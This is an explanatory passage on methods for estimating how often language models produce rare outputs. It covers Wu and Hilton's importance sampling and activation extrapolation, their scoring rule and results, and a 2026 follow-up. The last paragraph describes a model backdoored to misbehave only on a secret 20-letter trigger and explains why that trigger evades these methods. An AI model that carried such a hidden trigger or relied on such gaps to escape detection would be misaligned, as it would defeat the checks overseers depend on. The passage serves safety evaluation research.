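Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied a more controlled problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models that always choose the likeliest next token (a word or part of a word). They tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular rare token on eight kinds of artificial input, such as computer code and Spanish text. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these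 with about four billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

Two methods can estimate how often a language model will choose a token that is too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the model choose the token, then corrects the estimate for having oversampled those inputs. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the values in its last layer, and estimates from their distribution how often they would be extreme enough to make the model choose the token. One version of this second method splits the values for each input into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them across inputs, so a few thousand runs yield millions of combinations.

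To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, because missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. On two of the models, importance sampling averaged between 2.2 and 3.3 over the eight kinds of input, about the score of an estimate five or six times too low. Extrapolation averaged between 3.8 and 6.1, and giving every token the same estimate scored 6.5 and 6.9. So both approaches carried some information about events too rare to sample, but neither was precise.

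A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), identifies weaknesses in both importance sampling and extrapolation. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers them, so its estimate is zero. It also needs the exact probability of every input, which is available for artificial text but not for the questions people ask. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events because the two parts of the last-layer values are not independent and extreme values are common. The study proposes new scoring rules and a method that breaks the rare event into a series of score levels, as multilevel splitting does.

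All these methods work only if the inputs they examine show some sign of the failure. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret string of 20 random letters. A random 20-letter string would match it about once in 2 × 10^28 attempts. If the model behaves normally until the whole string is present, the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample don't indicate the failure, and no score rises to guide a search toward it.
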